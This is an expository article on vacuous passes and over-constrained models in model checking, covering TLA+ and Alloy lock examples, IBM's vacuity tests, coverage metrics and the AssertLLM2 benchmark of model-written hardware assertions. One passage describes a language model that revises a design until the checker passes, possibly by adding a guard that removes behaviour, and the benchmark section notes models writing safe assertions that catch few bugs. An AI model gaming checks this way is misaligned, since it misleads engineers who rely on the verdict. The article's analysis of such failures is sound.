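# Vacuous passes and over-constrained models in model checking of generated designs

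## What it means for a design to pass a model checker

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed it in the early 1980s, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for the work. Engineers use it most often on hardware, because a circuit has finitely many states and a checker can in principle visit them all. They also use it on network protocols and on software designs that have not yet been coded.

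If a model checker finishes, it either reports a pass or prints a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events in which the design violates the property. An engineer can read a counterexample and judge whether the real system could behave that way, but a pass comes with almost nothing to inspect. A pass could mean that the design handles every difficult case, or that those cases never arise in the model. A *vacuous pass* is a reported pass that gives no evidence that the design does what the property's author meant to require.

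### States, steps and properties

A design model is a simplified description of a system in a language with an exact meaning. A *state* assigns a value to every variable in the model, and a *step* takes the model from one state to the next. The author specifies the states the system may start in and the steps it may take from each state, which together determine everything the model can do. A *reachable state* is one the model can get to from an initial state in zero or more steps.

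An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, for instance that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. The weakest useful kind is the *type invariant*, which only fixes what kind of value each variable holds, such as a whole number or a list of messages. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer or every train arriving. Liveness properties usually need a *fairness assumption*, which is the assumption that the system eventually takes any step that stays possible. Without it, a model could violate every liveness property by taking no steps. A *deadlock* is a reachable state from which no step is possible.

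TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport designed for concurrent systems, and its model checker, TLC, recur in the cases of the 2020s. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes TLC's procedure, which is close to brute force. TLC computes all initial states, tests the invariants in them and puts them in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the state at the front, computes every state reachable in one step, tests the invariants in each new state and adds it to the back of the queue. If an invariant fails, TLC stops and prints a shortest path from an initial state to the failure. If a state has no successor, TLC reports a deadlock. The design passes when the queue is empty.

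For most specifications this search would never end, because message queues can grow and the number of processors is not fixed. The user therefore picks a finite instance, such as one with three processors and at most three messages in any queue. TLC still checks the invariants in a state that breaks such a limit, but it does not explore that state's successors. The version that Yu and his co-authors described could not check liveness, but later versions can.

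In Alloy, which Daniel Jackson's group at MIT developed, the user declares sets of objects and relations between them, then writes *facts*, conditions that always hold. A blank Alloy model permits every possible structure and each fact rules some out, whereas each line of a program adds something it can do. According to the Alloy Documentation, the command `run` searches for an instance, an arrangement of objects that fits the specification, and `check` searches for a counterexample to a claim. Both searches stay within a *scope*, a bound on the number of objects or steps. Alloy's *Syntax for check statements* describes the tool as "complete up to scope", meaning that Alloy will find a counterexample if one exists with no more objects in each top-level set than the scope allows.

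Even a small scope allows a huge number of combinations. One relation among five objects has 25 possible links and so 2^25 possible values, and five such relations have 2^125, more than 10^37. Alloy avoids listing them by translating the question into a Boolean formula for a satisfiability solver. Users of older versions had to model time and sequences of events by hand. HASLab's *An overview of Alloy* explains that Alloy 6 built changing state and temporal logic into the language, so it too can handle a protocol like the one below.

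### Two processes and a lock

Suppose two processes share a file and only one may write to it at a time. Each process is *idle*, *waiting* for its turn, or *critical*, which means that it is writing. This is a stock teaching example. The University of Washington's *Mutual exclusion example*, a lecture slide from 1997, gives each process the same three regions. The property everyone wants is *mutual exclusion*, the invariant that the two processes are never critical together. In TLA+ the steps of a correct design look like this:

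```
Start(p) == /\ st[p] = "idle"
            /\ st' = [st EXCEPT ![p] = "waiting"]

Enter(p) == /\ st[p] = "waiting"
            /\ \A q \in Proc \ {p} : st[q] # "critical"
            /\ st' = [st EXCEPT ![p] = "critical"]

Leave(p) == /\ st[p] = "critical"
            /\ st' = [st EXCEPT ![p] = "idle"]
```

Here `st[p]` holds the condition of process p, `/\` means "and", and the prime in `st'` marks the value after the step. The lines without a prime form the *guard*, which must be true for the step to be possible. The middle line of `Enter` is the lock. It lets a process into the critical section only if no other process is there, and the test and the entry happen in one indivisible step.

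Three other designs differ from this one by a line or two. The unlocked design drops the middle line of `Enter`. The one-at-a-time design drops it as well, and adds a guard to `Start` under which a process may begin waiting only while the other is idle. In the no-entry design the guard of `Enter` is simply false. With I, W and C for the three conditions, and the first letter for the first process, the reachable states are these:

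| Design | Reachable states | Number | Mutual exclusion | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | II, WI, IW, WW, CI, IC, CW, WC, CC | 9 | fails | none |
| Locked | II, WI, IW, WW, CI, IC, CW, WC | 8 | holds | none |
| One-at-a-time | II, WI, IW, CI, IC | 5 | holds | none |
| No-entry | II, WI, IW, WW | 4 | holds | at WW |

TLC stops on the unlocked design and reports a counterexample such as II, WI, WW, CW, CC. The other three designs all satisfy mutual exclusion, although only one of them contains a lock.

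The no-entry design is the easier one to catch. CSCI 1710's *Going Beyond Assertions*, a chapter from a Brown University course on modelling, notes that a protocol that never let anyone into the critical section would also guarantee mutual exclusion, so the designer needs at least one more property. TLC's deadlock check supplies one here, since both processes end up waiting with no next step. But according to the option list in the TLA+ documentation, the flag `-deadlock` switches that check off, despite its name. People have a legitimate reason to use the flag, because a design that finishes its work also ends in a state with no next step. The check also misses the problem if a waiting process may give up and return to idle, as it would after a timeout. The model still has the same four states and nobody ever writes to the file, but TLC finds no deadlock.

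The one-at-a-time design is much harder to diagnose because it never deadlocks and both processes write. It also satisfies the liveness property that every waiting process eventually becomes critical, given fairness assumptions on `Enter` and `Leave` for each process. Once a process is waiting, the other cannot take a step, so entry stays possible until it happens. The correct locked design fails this property under the same assumptions. While the first process waits, the second can repeatedly enter, leave and start waiting again. The first cannot enter while the second is inside, so entry never stays possible and the fairness assumption never forces it. Someone who compared only the checker's reports would therefore choose the design without a lock. The locked design passes only if the designer makes the stronger assumption that a step which becomes possible again and again eventually occurs.

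The problem is that the guard makes four states unreachable. WW, CW and WC are the contested states that the lock exists to handle, and without them the model cannot reach CC either. The guard restricts the lock's callers, but nothing in the code would make real callers obey it.

Counting how often TLC took each step, known as *action coverage*, exposes the no-entry design because `Enter` has a count of zero. TLC collects these counts only on request. They don't help with the one-at-a-time design, where TLC takes all three steps. The formula-replacement test that grew out of IBM's hardware checks doesn't help either, since it alters the property and not the design. A *reachability check* does work. The engineer claims that the two processes are never both waiting and expects the checker to refute the claim. TLC refutes it for the locked design with the trace II, WI, WW. For the one-at-a-time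 design the claim passes, which shows that the design never reaches WW. The engineer has to think of checking for WW, because a check that the first process can become critical would find CI in both designs and miss the problem.

### Four sources of a vacuous pass

The most extreme source of vacuous passes is a model with no behaviour at all. If the condition on initial states contradicts itself, TLC starts with an empty queue and has no states in which an invariant could fail. Similarly, if the facts in an Alloy model contradict each other, the model has no instances and therefore no counterexamples, so `check` succeeds for any claim and for its negation. Using `run` without a claim exposes the problem because it finds no instance, but that result can also have another cause. The Alloy Documentation warns that a predicate that seems inconsistent may be consistent under another scope, and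 Practical Alloy's *Encoding test instances* notes that a command with too few atoms (Alloy's word for individual objects) to represent the wanted instance is trivially inconsistent.

More often, a model has some behaviour but too little. An *over-constrained model* is a design model whose assumptions or guards exclude some or all of the behaviour that the real system has. The one-at-a-time and no-entry designs are both examples. Such a guard seldom looks like a mistake. Nearly every model has to include assumptions about the mechanism's environment, because without them it would fail for reasons no designer could fix, but any of these assumptions may be false of the real system. In a model that does not separate them from the mechanism, "a process starts waiting only while the other is idle" reads like another rule of the protocol.

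A pass can also be empty when the model is good, if the property rules nothing out. The example's type invariant requires each process to be idle, waiting or critical. All nine states satisfy it, including CC. If a user lists only this invariant, TLC will correctly report no error for the unlocked design.

The last source is a scope too small to contain the failure. With only one process in the model, the unlocked design has three reachable states and satisfies mutual exclusion, because a collision requires two processes. The official Alloy tutorial's *File System Lesson I Walkthrough* gives a similar example. It checks a claim named `Wrong`, and Alloy finds a counterexample. When the check is repeated with a scope of 2, Alloy finds none, because the smallest counterexample is larger than that. The tutorial calls this an unavoidable risk and appeals to the *small scope hypothesis*, which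 holds that most errors show up in small examples. The hypothesis is a sensible working rule for invariants, but choosing a large enough scope for a particular design still takes judgement.

The limits that make a model finite can also let a false liveness property pass. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and repeatedly goes up by 2, with a fairness assumption that it keeps counting. It never reaches 1. To check the property "the counter eventually equals 1" with TLC, the user must cap the counter, perhaps at 10. Every behaviour within the cap then gets stuck at some number, which violates the fairness assumption. TLC checks the property only on fair behaviours, and none are left, so it reports no error. Raising the cap to a thousand gives the same result. The cap leaves no behaviour to check, as a contradiction in the facts would, but a user who saw a healthy number of reachable states in the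 output would have no reason to suspect this.

All four sources are older than language models, and an engineer who knows the system has some protection against them. She expects two processes to queue for the file now and then, and may wonder why they never do. When a language model writes both the design and the properties, that independent check may be missing, because the same misreading of the system can produce both a bad guard and a property too weak to catch it. Language models also let people use TLA+ without being able to read it, and these people have little to go on besides the checker's verdict. If the language model keeps revising until the checker passes, or is rewarded for a pass, the easiest revision may be one that removes behaviour. In the unlocked design, adding one condition to `Start` is enough to get a pass.

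## Formulas that passed for the wrong reason in IBM's hardware checks

IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, Israel, began using model checking in the 1990s to verify the company's chip designs. Engineers wrote formulas describing how a circuit should behave, and the checker tested the design against them. In 1997 the laboratory's researchers Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh published a method for detecting meaningless passes. A longer version followed in 2001.

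Beer's group had a practical motive. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes their estimate that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. The group said these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% is one laboratory's rule of thumb and describes only first runs, before any corrections. At that rate, an engineer who wrote a hundred formulas for a new circuit and checked only whether they passed would accept about twenty vacuous passes.

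The *environment* is a model of everything around the circuit. Engineers usually check one block of a chip at a time, so they write this second model to supply the block's inputs. Suppose they check an arbiter, the circuit that decides which unit may use a shared bus, for the property that every request eventually gets a grant. A mistake in the environment may keep the request line low forever. The arbiter may have a register stuck in reset, so that requests vanish before they reach its logic. Or the engineer may have mistyped the formula so that it describes a combination of signals that cannot occur. In each case the formula passes because the request it describes never occurs. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that if the environment is the cause, it guarantees the property by itself, so any circuit connected to it will pass, even an arbiter with its grant wire cut.

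Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant had described the simplest form of the problem in 1994 and called it *antecedent failure*: an "if A then B" property holds only because A never occurs. An engineer who suspects this can check whether A is reachable. The method from Haifa was more general because it didn't depend on an engineer's suspicion and could also find parts of a formula other than the "if" that had no effect on the result.

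### Replacing part of a formula with a constant

Engineers write these properties in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment from now on" and X means "at the next moment". The arbiter's property is G(req → F grant).

To check whether the pass depends on the grants, the engineer replaces F grant with *false*. The new formula, G(req → false), simplifies to G ¬req, which means that no request ever occurs. If the checker passes this formula too, the original pass was vacuous. If it refutes the formula, the model does contain a request, and the original pass depended on a grant following it.

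Whether the replacement should be *false* or *true* depends on the part's *polarity*, which is positive if the part stands under an even number of negations and negative if it stands under an odd number. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so A has negative polarity and B has positive polarity. Making a positive part harder to satisfy makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, so the strictest replacement is *false*. Making a negative part easier to satisfy has the same effect, so its strictest replacement is *true*.

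The engineer tests req by replacing it with *true*. The formula becomes G(true → F grant), or GF grant, which means that grants keep occurring forever, whether or not any unit requests the bus. If the checker passes this too, the original pass did not depend on the requests. This result is harder to interpret than the previous one because the grant line may be stuck high, which is a bug, or the arbiter may offer the bus to each unit in rotation, which is a good design.

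The same recipe also finds vacuous passes that don't involve antecedent failure. Suppose a unit that has made a request must see a busy signal until its grant arrives: G(req → X(busy U grant)), where U means "until". With busy replaced by *false*, the "until" part holds only if the grant comes at once, so the formula becomes G(req → X grant). If that also passes, the busy signal had no effect on the result. Requests occur, but no unit ever has to wait for its grant. This is suspicious in an arbiter for a shared bus, and the most likely explanation is an environment in which two units never ask at the same time, as with the one-at-a-time lock.

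### The general test and its cost

Beer's group gave an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of formulas. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to richer temporal logics and to every part of a formula, and they published a journal version in 2003. In their definition, a subformula ψ *does not affect* a formula φ in a model M if no replacement for ψ changes whether M satisfies φ. M satisfies φ *vacuously* if it satisfies φ and some subformula of φ does not affect φ in M.

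The definition would require infinitely many checks, because infinitely many formulas could replace ψ, but polarity reduces them to one. If ψ occurs once, with positive polarity, replacing it with *false* gives the strongest version of φ, because *false* implies every formula. A model that satisfies this version satisfies all the others. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, write the strongest version as φ[ψ ← ⊥], where ⊥ stands for *false* if ψ is positive and for *true* if it is negative.

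The algorithm checks φ. If φ fails, the user deals with the counterexample before going further. If φ passes, the algorithm builds φ[ψ ← ⊥] for each subformula ψ, checks it, and reports each ψ for which this stronger formula also passes.

This takes one more run per subformula, and the runs are no harder than the first, since replacing a part with a constant never makes a formula longer. An engineer who only wants to know whether the pass is vacuous can test just the individual signals, because if a large part of a formula does not affect the verdict, neither does any smaller part inside it. For G(req → F grant), that means two extra runs. Testing the larger parts as well helps with diagnosis, because it shows how much of the formula does not affect the verdict.

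Purandare and Somenzi noted in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002) that Kupferman and Vardi had not examined how practical or useful the more thorough check was. The paper's algorithms work on CTL, a temporal logic in which each time operator is paired with either "on every path" or "on some path". They checked thoroughly for vacuity with very small overhead, and occasionally took less time than plain model checking. They can save time because if a stronger formula passes, the original must pass too, and because two formulas that differ in one place share most of their subformulas.

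### A trace to go with the pass

When the checker refutes a stronger formula, it also prints a counterexample. Because the model satisfies the original formula, this counterexample shows one way the original formula passes. An *interesting witness* is a behaviour that satisfies a property by exercising all of it.

For example, the locked design for two processes satisfies the property "whenever the first process is waiting, it eventually becomes critical" under the stronger fairness assumption. Replacing "eventually becomes critical" with *false* gives "the first process never waits", which the checker refutes with the trace II, WI. Replacing "is waiting" with *true* gives "the first process becomes critical again and again". A behaviour in which the first process stays idle forever refutes this. Neither trace illustrates the original property well, because the first trace can stop before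 the process becomes critical, and in the second the process never waits.

A single behaviour that refutes both stronger formulas does better. To get one, the engineer claims that every behaviour satisfies at least one of them and expects a counterexample:

```
II, WI, CI, II, II, II, ...
```

The first process asks, enters, leaves and never asks again. Every part of the property has a role in this trace, so the pass is not vacuous. Some non-vacuous formulas have no such trace. If the first process had to choose between staying idle forever and asking forever, separate behaviours would refute the two stronger formulas, but no single behaviour would refute both.

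Reading the trace is also useful in itself, because an engineer may notice that the second process never moves and ask for a witness in which it does.

### Formulas that mention the same signal twice

The shortcut with *true* and *false* works only when the subformula has a single polarity. In G(p → X p), or "whenever the lamp is on, it is still on at the next moment", the first p is negative and the second positive, so neither constant is the most demanding replacement for both. Substituting either one makes the formula trivially true, so a test that used only constants would flag this property as vacuous in every model, including those where it is informative.

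Testing each mention separately avoids the difficulty, but it shows only whether one mention matters, not whether the lamp does. To test the lamp, the engineer has to replace both mentions at once with something that varies from state to state. In CTL a subformula affects the verdict only through the set of states in which it holds, so in principle the engineer could try every set. The locked design has 8 reachable states and therefore 256 sets, and each further state doubles the number. Kupferman and Vardi proved that deciding whether a subformula with several occurrences is irrelevant is co-NP-complete for CTL. Roughly, a set that changes the verdict is easy to confirm once found, but no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

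In 2003, Roy Armoni and his co-authors raised a deeper objection, arguing that the definition itself gives unstable answers. Suppose a control panel has one lamp, p, that is always on. Nothing on this panel ever changes, so any formula about its present and future has the same truth value at every moment. G(p → X p) therefore stays true whatever formula replaces p, which makes it vacuous in p by the definition. If the panel gains a second lamp, q, that blinks and has no connection to the first, replacing p with q gives "if the blinking lamp is on, it stays on", which is false. The property is no longer vacuous, although nothing about the first lamp has changed. Armoni's group found that the answer can also depend on the logic. Adding an operator for "at the previous moment" to the language can change the same formula on the same model from vacuous to non-vacuous.

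Their alternative, *trace vacuity*, replaces p with a new signal that may take any value at any moment, even if nothing in the model behaves that way. The new signal can blink on both panels, so the property is non-vacuous on both. For linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes behaviours one at a time, detecting this kind of vacuity is in the same complexity class as model checking.

Gurfinkel and Chechik accept the objection but show that the remedy fails for logics such as CTL, which can refer to several possible futures at once. Their example is the property AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p), where A means "on every path". It requires that in every state, either all possible next states have p or none do. They compare two models that no CTL formula distinguishes. One has a single state that loops back to itself, and the other has two identically labeled states, at least one of which can lead to either.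 In the single-state model, a new signal put in place of p has only one next value at each step, so the property holds whatever values the signal takes. In the two-state model, the signal can be on in one state and off in the other, which makes the property fail. Under trace vacuity, the property is therefore vacuous in the first model and non-vacuous in the second, even though both models represent the same behavior.

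Gurfinkel and Chechik propose *bisimulation vacuity*. Two models are *bisimilar* if each can match the other's steps indefinitely. A formula is vacuous in a part if replacing that part with a new signal gives the same verdict for every value of the signal in every model bisimilar to the original. This definition gives the same answer for the one-state and the two-state model. Detecting this kind of vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete, a further exponential worse, for the richer logic CTL\*. However, Gurfinkel and Chechik show that for formulas that quantify only over all paths, detecting vacuous passes reduces to ordinary model checking. Most requirements of the form "the circuit must always" belong to this class.

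When a subformula occurs only once, all these definitions agree with the original one, and replacing the subformula with *true* or *false* is still a correct test. The dispute is about properties that mention the same signal more than once. Some hardware properties do, such as a requirement that a value stay stable, but the arbiter's property and mutual exclusion do not.

### Vacuous passes that nobody minds

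A more damaging complaint from users was that not every vacuous pass was a problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, contrasts these reports with the increasing computation that definitions of vacuity required. A user could wait a long time for results that did not interest her.

Ben-David and Kupferman retell an example from Chechik and her co-authors. The property for a traffic light is that whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green, written G(car → F green). Many lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is there. The vacuity test replaces car with *true*, which gives GF green. That formula holds for such a light, so the test reports a vacuous pass. The stronger formula GF green would suit this light, but teams often apply one generic set of formulas to many systems, and GF green would be wrong for traffic lights that wait for cars.

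Designers who see many false alarms of this sort may begin to ignore vacuity reports altogether. Ben-David and Kupferman note that some tools came to report only particular kinds of vacuity so that users would not lose patience.

This may seem to conflict with the claim from Haifa that vacuous passes always point to a real problem, probably partly because the two groups counted different things as vacuous. The 1997 definition did not test every subformula, because Beer's group held that some replacements yield nothing interesting. Kupferman and Vardi's test covers every subformula, including the "if" part, and replacing that part produces the traffic-light alarm.

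Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah (2007) responded by narrowing the definition of vacuity to *temporal antecedent failure*, which extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over time. For example, a formula may require a grant whenever a request, two busy cycles and a ready signal occur in that order. If the model produces many requests and busy cycles but never the full sequence, the formula passes without a grant ever being due. Checking only for requests would miss the problem. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the formula, and is extremely easy to detect. They based the definition on regular expressions, patterns for sequences of events, which had become the main way of writing such properties in industry.

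Chechik and her co-authors instead proposed calling a pass vacuous only if it depends solely on the environment. Under this definition, the pass is still vacuous for the arbiter whose environment never makes a request, but not for the periodic traffic light, because the light itself produces the green phases.

Ben-David, who had worked on both the original method and the narrower one, later criticized each of these lines. She and Kupferman believe that some real vacuities do not depend on the environment alone. They also note that nobody had formally justified the claim that antecedent failures are the interesting cases, or argued that the classification was exhaustive. They propose keeping all the results and ranking them.

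The ranking scores each stronger formula that passed by the probability that a random behaviour satisfies it. In this behaviour, every signal is on or off with probability 1/2 at every moment, independently of everything else. The chance that no request occurs in n moments is (1/2)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so G ¬req has probability 0. Grants are certain to keep recurring, so GF grant has probability 1. Reports on the least probable formulas are the most urgent. Random behaviour would practically never satisfy such a formula, so a model that does is restricted in some way, and the engineer should find out how. The empty arbiter goes to the top of the list and the periodic traffic light to the bottom, which agrees with the engineers' intuition.

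Computing these probabilities exactly is PSPACE-complete, so Ben-David and Kupferman estimate them from the structure of the formula. A signal gets 1/2, a negation gets 1 minus the estimate of what it negates, and a conjunction gets the product of its two parts. The rule for "until" comes from the observation that φ U ψ holds either if ψ holds now, or if ψ does not hold now but φ does and φ U ψ holds at the next moment. Writing a and b for the estimates of φ and ψ, and u for the estimate of φ U ψ, this gives

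u = b + (1 − b) · a · u, and so u = b / (1 − (1 − b) · a).

The product rule assumes that the parts are independent, which can be wrong. For example, it gives the contradiction p ∧ ¬p a probability of 1/4 when the true probability is 0. They accept such errors partly because a formula with this odd structure is worth checking anyway, and they show that errors that would hide a real vacuity are rare.

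The method separates results less well for invariants. Ben-David and Kupferman prove that every formula of the form G φ has probability 0 or 1, and the probability is 0 unless φ is close to a tautology. An engineer whose properties are mostly invariants would therefore find nearly all the alarms at the top of the list, and they suggest a refinement for this case. Low-ranked results can still be useful. They note that if GF grant passes, the system satisfies a fairness condition that its designer may not have known about.

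### Properties that are weak or beside the point

Vacuity detection shows whether each part of the formula contributed to the pass, but the engineer still has to judge whether the formula was worth checking.

For the small lock designs, mutual exclusion is G ¬(c1 ∧ c2), where c1 means that the first process is critical and c2 that the second is. Replacing c1 with *true* gives G ¬c2, "the second process is never critical". The no-entry design also satisfies this formula, so the test exposes its pass as vacuous, even in the version with timeouts that never deadlocks. The checker refutes G ¬c2 for both the locked design and the one-at-a-time design, with the same trace, II, IW, IC. Both designs therefore pass mutual exclusion non-vacuously, and an engineer can't tell from the witness that only the first has a lock.

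A different property, "if the first process is waiting while the second is critical, the first does not enter at the next step", would have distinguished the two designs. Replacing its "then" part with *false* gives the claim that the first process never waits while the second is critical. The checker refutes this claim for the locked design with the counterexample II, IW, IC, WC, and passes it for the one-at-a-time design, where WC is unreachable. The test can therefore find missing behaviour if some property mentions it. As with the reachability check for WW, though, the engineer has to think of contention first.

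Some weak properties also pass the vacuity test. The test flags a tautology such as "the process is critical or it is not", which is vacuous in every model. But it does not flag the example's type invariant, written for the first process as G(i ∨ w ∨ c). Replacing i with *false* gives a formula that fails in the initial state. Replacing w gives one that fails as soon as the process waits, and replacing c gives one that fails as soon as it enters the critical section. Since every part of the invariant affects the result, its pass is non-vacuous even in the unlocked design.

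The arbiter's own property has similar gaps. G(req → F grant) holds non-vacuously for an arbiter that takes a million cycles to grant a request. It also holds if two units share one grant signal and the bus always goes to the unit that did not ask, because the formula does not specify which unit gets the bus. Coverage measures, which came out of the same hardware work, look for such gaps by altering the circuit rather than the formula and checking whether any formula then fails.

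## How much of a hardware design its proved assertions check

Vacuity detection is applied to one formula at a time. Fifty formulas could all pass non-vacuously and still check only a small part of the circuit. In *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999), Hoskote, Kam and colleagues at Intel proposed a way to measure how much of a circuit a set of formulas checks. They noted that even an exhaustive check can miss a bug if its effects violate none of the formulas.

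Engineers who test a circuit by simulating it on chosen inputs look for gaps by counting which lines of the design's code ran. This count is useless for model checking because the checker visits every reachable state whatever the property is, so every property would score 100%. *Property coverage in formal verification* (2002), a patent on the Intel method, illustrates the problem with a counter that goes from 0 to 4 and starts again. The property is that the counter goes up by one if it is below its limit and is neither stalled nor reset. This constrains the count only in the step after those conditions hold, so a counter that reset to 3 instead of 0 would pass.

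### Flipping one signal in one state

The engineer chooses an *observed signal*. For each reachable state, the method considers a copy of the design that differs only in having the opposite value of that signal in that state. If the property fails on the copy, the state is *covered* for that signal. Coverage is the fraction of reachable states that are covered. With several properties, a state counts as covered if at least one of them covers it.

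Take an arbiter that serves a single unit and has four states. From Idle it can stay where it is or move to Asked. It then always moves on to Granted, to Done and back to Idle. Two properties hold for it, and neither pass is vacuous. The *response* property is G(req → F grant), as before. The *no-stray-grant* property is G(¬req → X ¬grant), or "if the unit is not requesting now, there is no grant at the next moment". Flipping the grant signal in each state gives these results:

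| State | req | grant | Response after the flip | No-stray-grant after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | off | off | holds | fails |
| Asked | on | off | holds | fails |
| Granted | off | on | fails | holds |
| Done | off | off | holds | fails |

The response property covers one of the four states, or 25%. It would also pass for an arbiter whose grant line is always on. The no-stray-grant property covers the other three states, so together they cover 100%. The list of uncovered states is more useful than the percentage because it shows where another property is needed.

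Under this definition, the response property can score zero even though it plainly requires a grant. If the arbiter held the grant for two moments instead of one, flipping either would leave the other in place, so the property would still hold after each flip. The patent describes this problem for all "until" properties. The remedy is to rewrite the formula before measuring, so that the first state in which the awaited signal appears counts as covered. The algorithm takes roughly as much computation as model checking, but handles only part of the temporal logic CTL. Jayakumar, Purandare and Somenzi (2003) later extended it to a larger part in *Dos and don'ts of CTL state coverage estimation*.

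Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, found some of the algorithm's results counterintuitive. Two equivalent formulas can get different coverage, and a tautology about a signal covers every state in which the signal is on, when it should cover none. They adapted the idea of flipping a signal to circuits, where a signal stored in a register helps determine the next state, so flipping it has to change the circuit's transitions as well as the state's label. They also proposed fixing a signal at 0 or at 1 everywhere and checking whether any property fails. They excluded input signals, because the environment sets those and the circuit has to work for every value.

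*A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, a companion paper by Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, deals with states that the design visits many times. Flipping a signal on every visit can give a different result from flipping it on a single visit, and neither test is stricter than the other. Suppose a lamp is always on. The property "the lamp is on at some moment" fails if the lamp is off on every visit, but still holds if it is off on only one. The property "if the lamp is on, it stays on" holds if the lamp is off on every visit, but fails if it goes off once.

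None of these measures detects behaviour missing from the model. Chockler and colleagues consider a definition under which a state is covered if removing it makes the property fail. Removing behaviour cannot violate a property about all behaviours, so such a property would cover nothing. An over-constrained model passes for the same reason. Flipping does not help, because it tests only the states that remain. In the correct locked design for two processes, mutual exclusion covers the four of eight reachable states in which exactly one process is critical. In the one-at-a-time design, it covers two of five. Coverage of 50% and 40% would give an engineer no reason to suspect that only the first design contains a lock.

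Commercial tools offer a separate measure for this called *over-constraint coverage*, which *Fast Track Formal Verification Signoff* defines as finding parts of the circuit that the checker cannot reach because of constraints in the test set-up. It works only if the circuit has code for the excluded case. The one-at-a-time design has no such code, so the measure would detect nothing.

### Wiring, proofs and inserted bugs

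Flipping signals state by state takes a lot of computation, and engineers today mostly use three other measures. *Cone-of-influence coverage* counts all the logic that feeds, directly or through other logic, into the signals an assertion mentions. It depends only on the wiring. In the four-state arbiter, the whole circuit feeds into the signals in the response property, so the property scores 100%, compared with 25% under the flipping definition. Even the assertion "the grant is on or off", which is always true, covers all the logic that drives the grant under this measure.

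*Proof-core coverage* counts only the logic that the solver needed for its proof. For the assertion "the grant is on or off", which is always true, it counts none. It is a much better guide than the cone of influence, but a proof can need a piece of logic without checking everything that logic does.

The third measure is a mutation test on the circuit. A program makes a small change to the design's code, such as deleting a branch or replacing "and" with "or", and the checker runs the assertions again on the changed design, called a mutant. If at least one assertion fails, the set has *killed* the mutant. One edit can alter the design in many states at once, as a real mistake would. *Qualification of formal properties for productive automotive microcontroller verification* describes two ways to make the change. Engineers can edit the design's source, which any tool can read, or a tool can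 edit its own internal model of the design.

Some edits do not change the design's behaviour, so no correct assertion can detect them. These *equivalent mutants* make the score too low unless someone removes them. The score can also be too high if the edits are easier to detect than the mistakes designers make.

### Proved assertions and detected bugs in AssertLLM2

Most hardware projects that use assertions write them in SystemVerilog. The checker tests them against the circuit's RTL (register-transfer level) code, the description from which tools build the chip. Several groups now use language models to write the assertions, and many have judged them mainly by whether they compile and pass. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that also measures whether the assertions detect bugs.

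The benchmark has 83 open-source designs, ranging from serial-port controllers to processors, each with at least 200 lines of code. Every design comes with a cleaned-up specification, a trusted version of the RTL and 20 copies with one inserted bug each. A program inserts the bugs, for example by making the design shift a value by the wrong distance or by swapping two connections. An equivalence checker removes edits that do not change behaviour.

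In the main test, a language model sees only the specification. JasperGold, a commercial verification tool from Cadence, checks the model's assertions against the trusted RTL, and only those it proves are tested on the buggy copies. Otherwise, an assertion that is false of the correct design would probably fail on the buggy copies too and be counted as detecting the bugs. Wu and colleagues ran six models three times on each design. The table gives their per-run averages, except in the last column, which gives the bugs detected by the merged assertions from all three runs. The share proved is calculated from their average counts per design.

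| Model | Share proved | Cone of influence | Proof core | Bugs detected, one run | Bugs detected, three runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73% (22 of 30) | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% (13 of 20) | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59% (13 of 22) | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% (21 of 38) | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
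| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 44% (8 of 18) | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 38% (5 of 13) | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks fourth by the share of assertions proved but first by bugs detected in one run. GPT-5.2 ranks first by the share proved but fourth by bugs detected when the three runs are merged. Gemini 2.5 Pro detects the most bugs in the merged runs, with an average of 39 proved assertions per design against 65 for GPT-5.2. Choosing a model by the share of assertions proved would therefore favor one that writes safe assertions, which are not necessarily the ones that catch bugs.

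The drop from column to column is larger than any difference between the leading models. Their assertions connect to about 60% of the design (cone coverage), the proofs use a little over 20% of it (proof coverage), and a single run detects about 10% of the bugs, or roughly two out of 20. Wu and colleagues write that detection peaks in the "high-20% range", but the highest average in their results is 18.5%. Individual designs can also depart from this pattern, as with the encryption circuit PRESENT, where the assertions had nearly complete cone and proof coverage but detected only a moderate share of the bugs.

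These scores are based on small local edits, which only approximate real design mistakes. An assertion that JasperGold could not prove in the time allowed adds nothing to the score, even if it is correct. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Who decides whether a pass is vacuous

A vacuous assertion raises the share of assertions proved in such a benchmark, but it will rarely detect a bug, because it can fail only if the bug makes its "if" part occur. AssertLLM2 therefore gives vacuous passes little credit for bug detection, but does not report how many there were.

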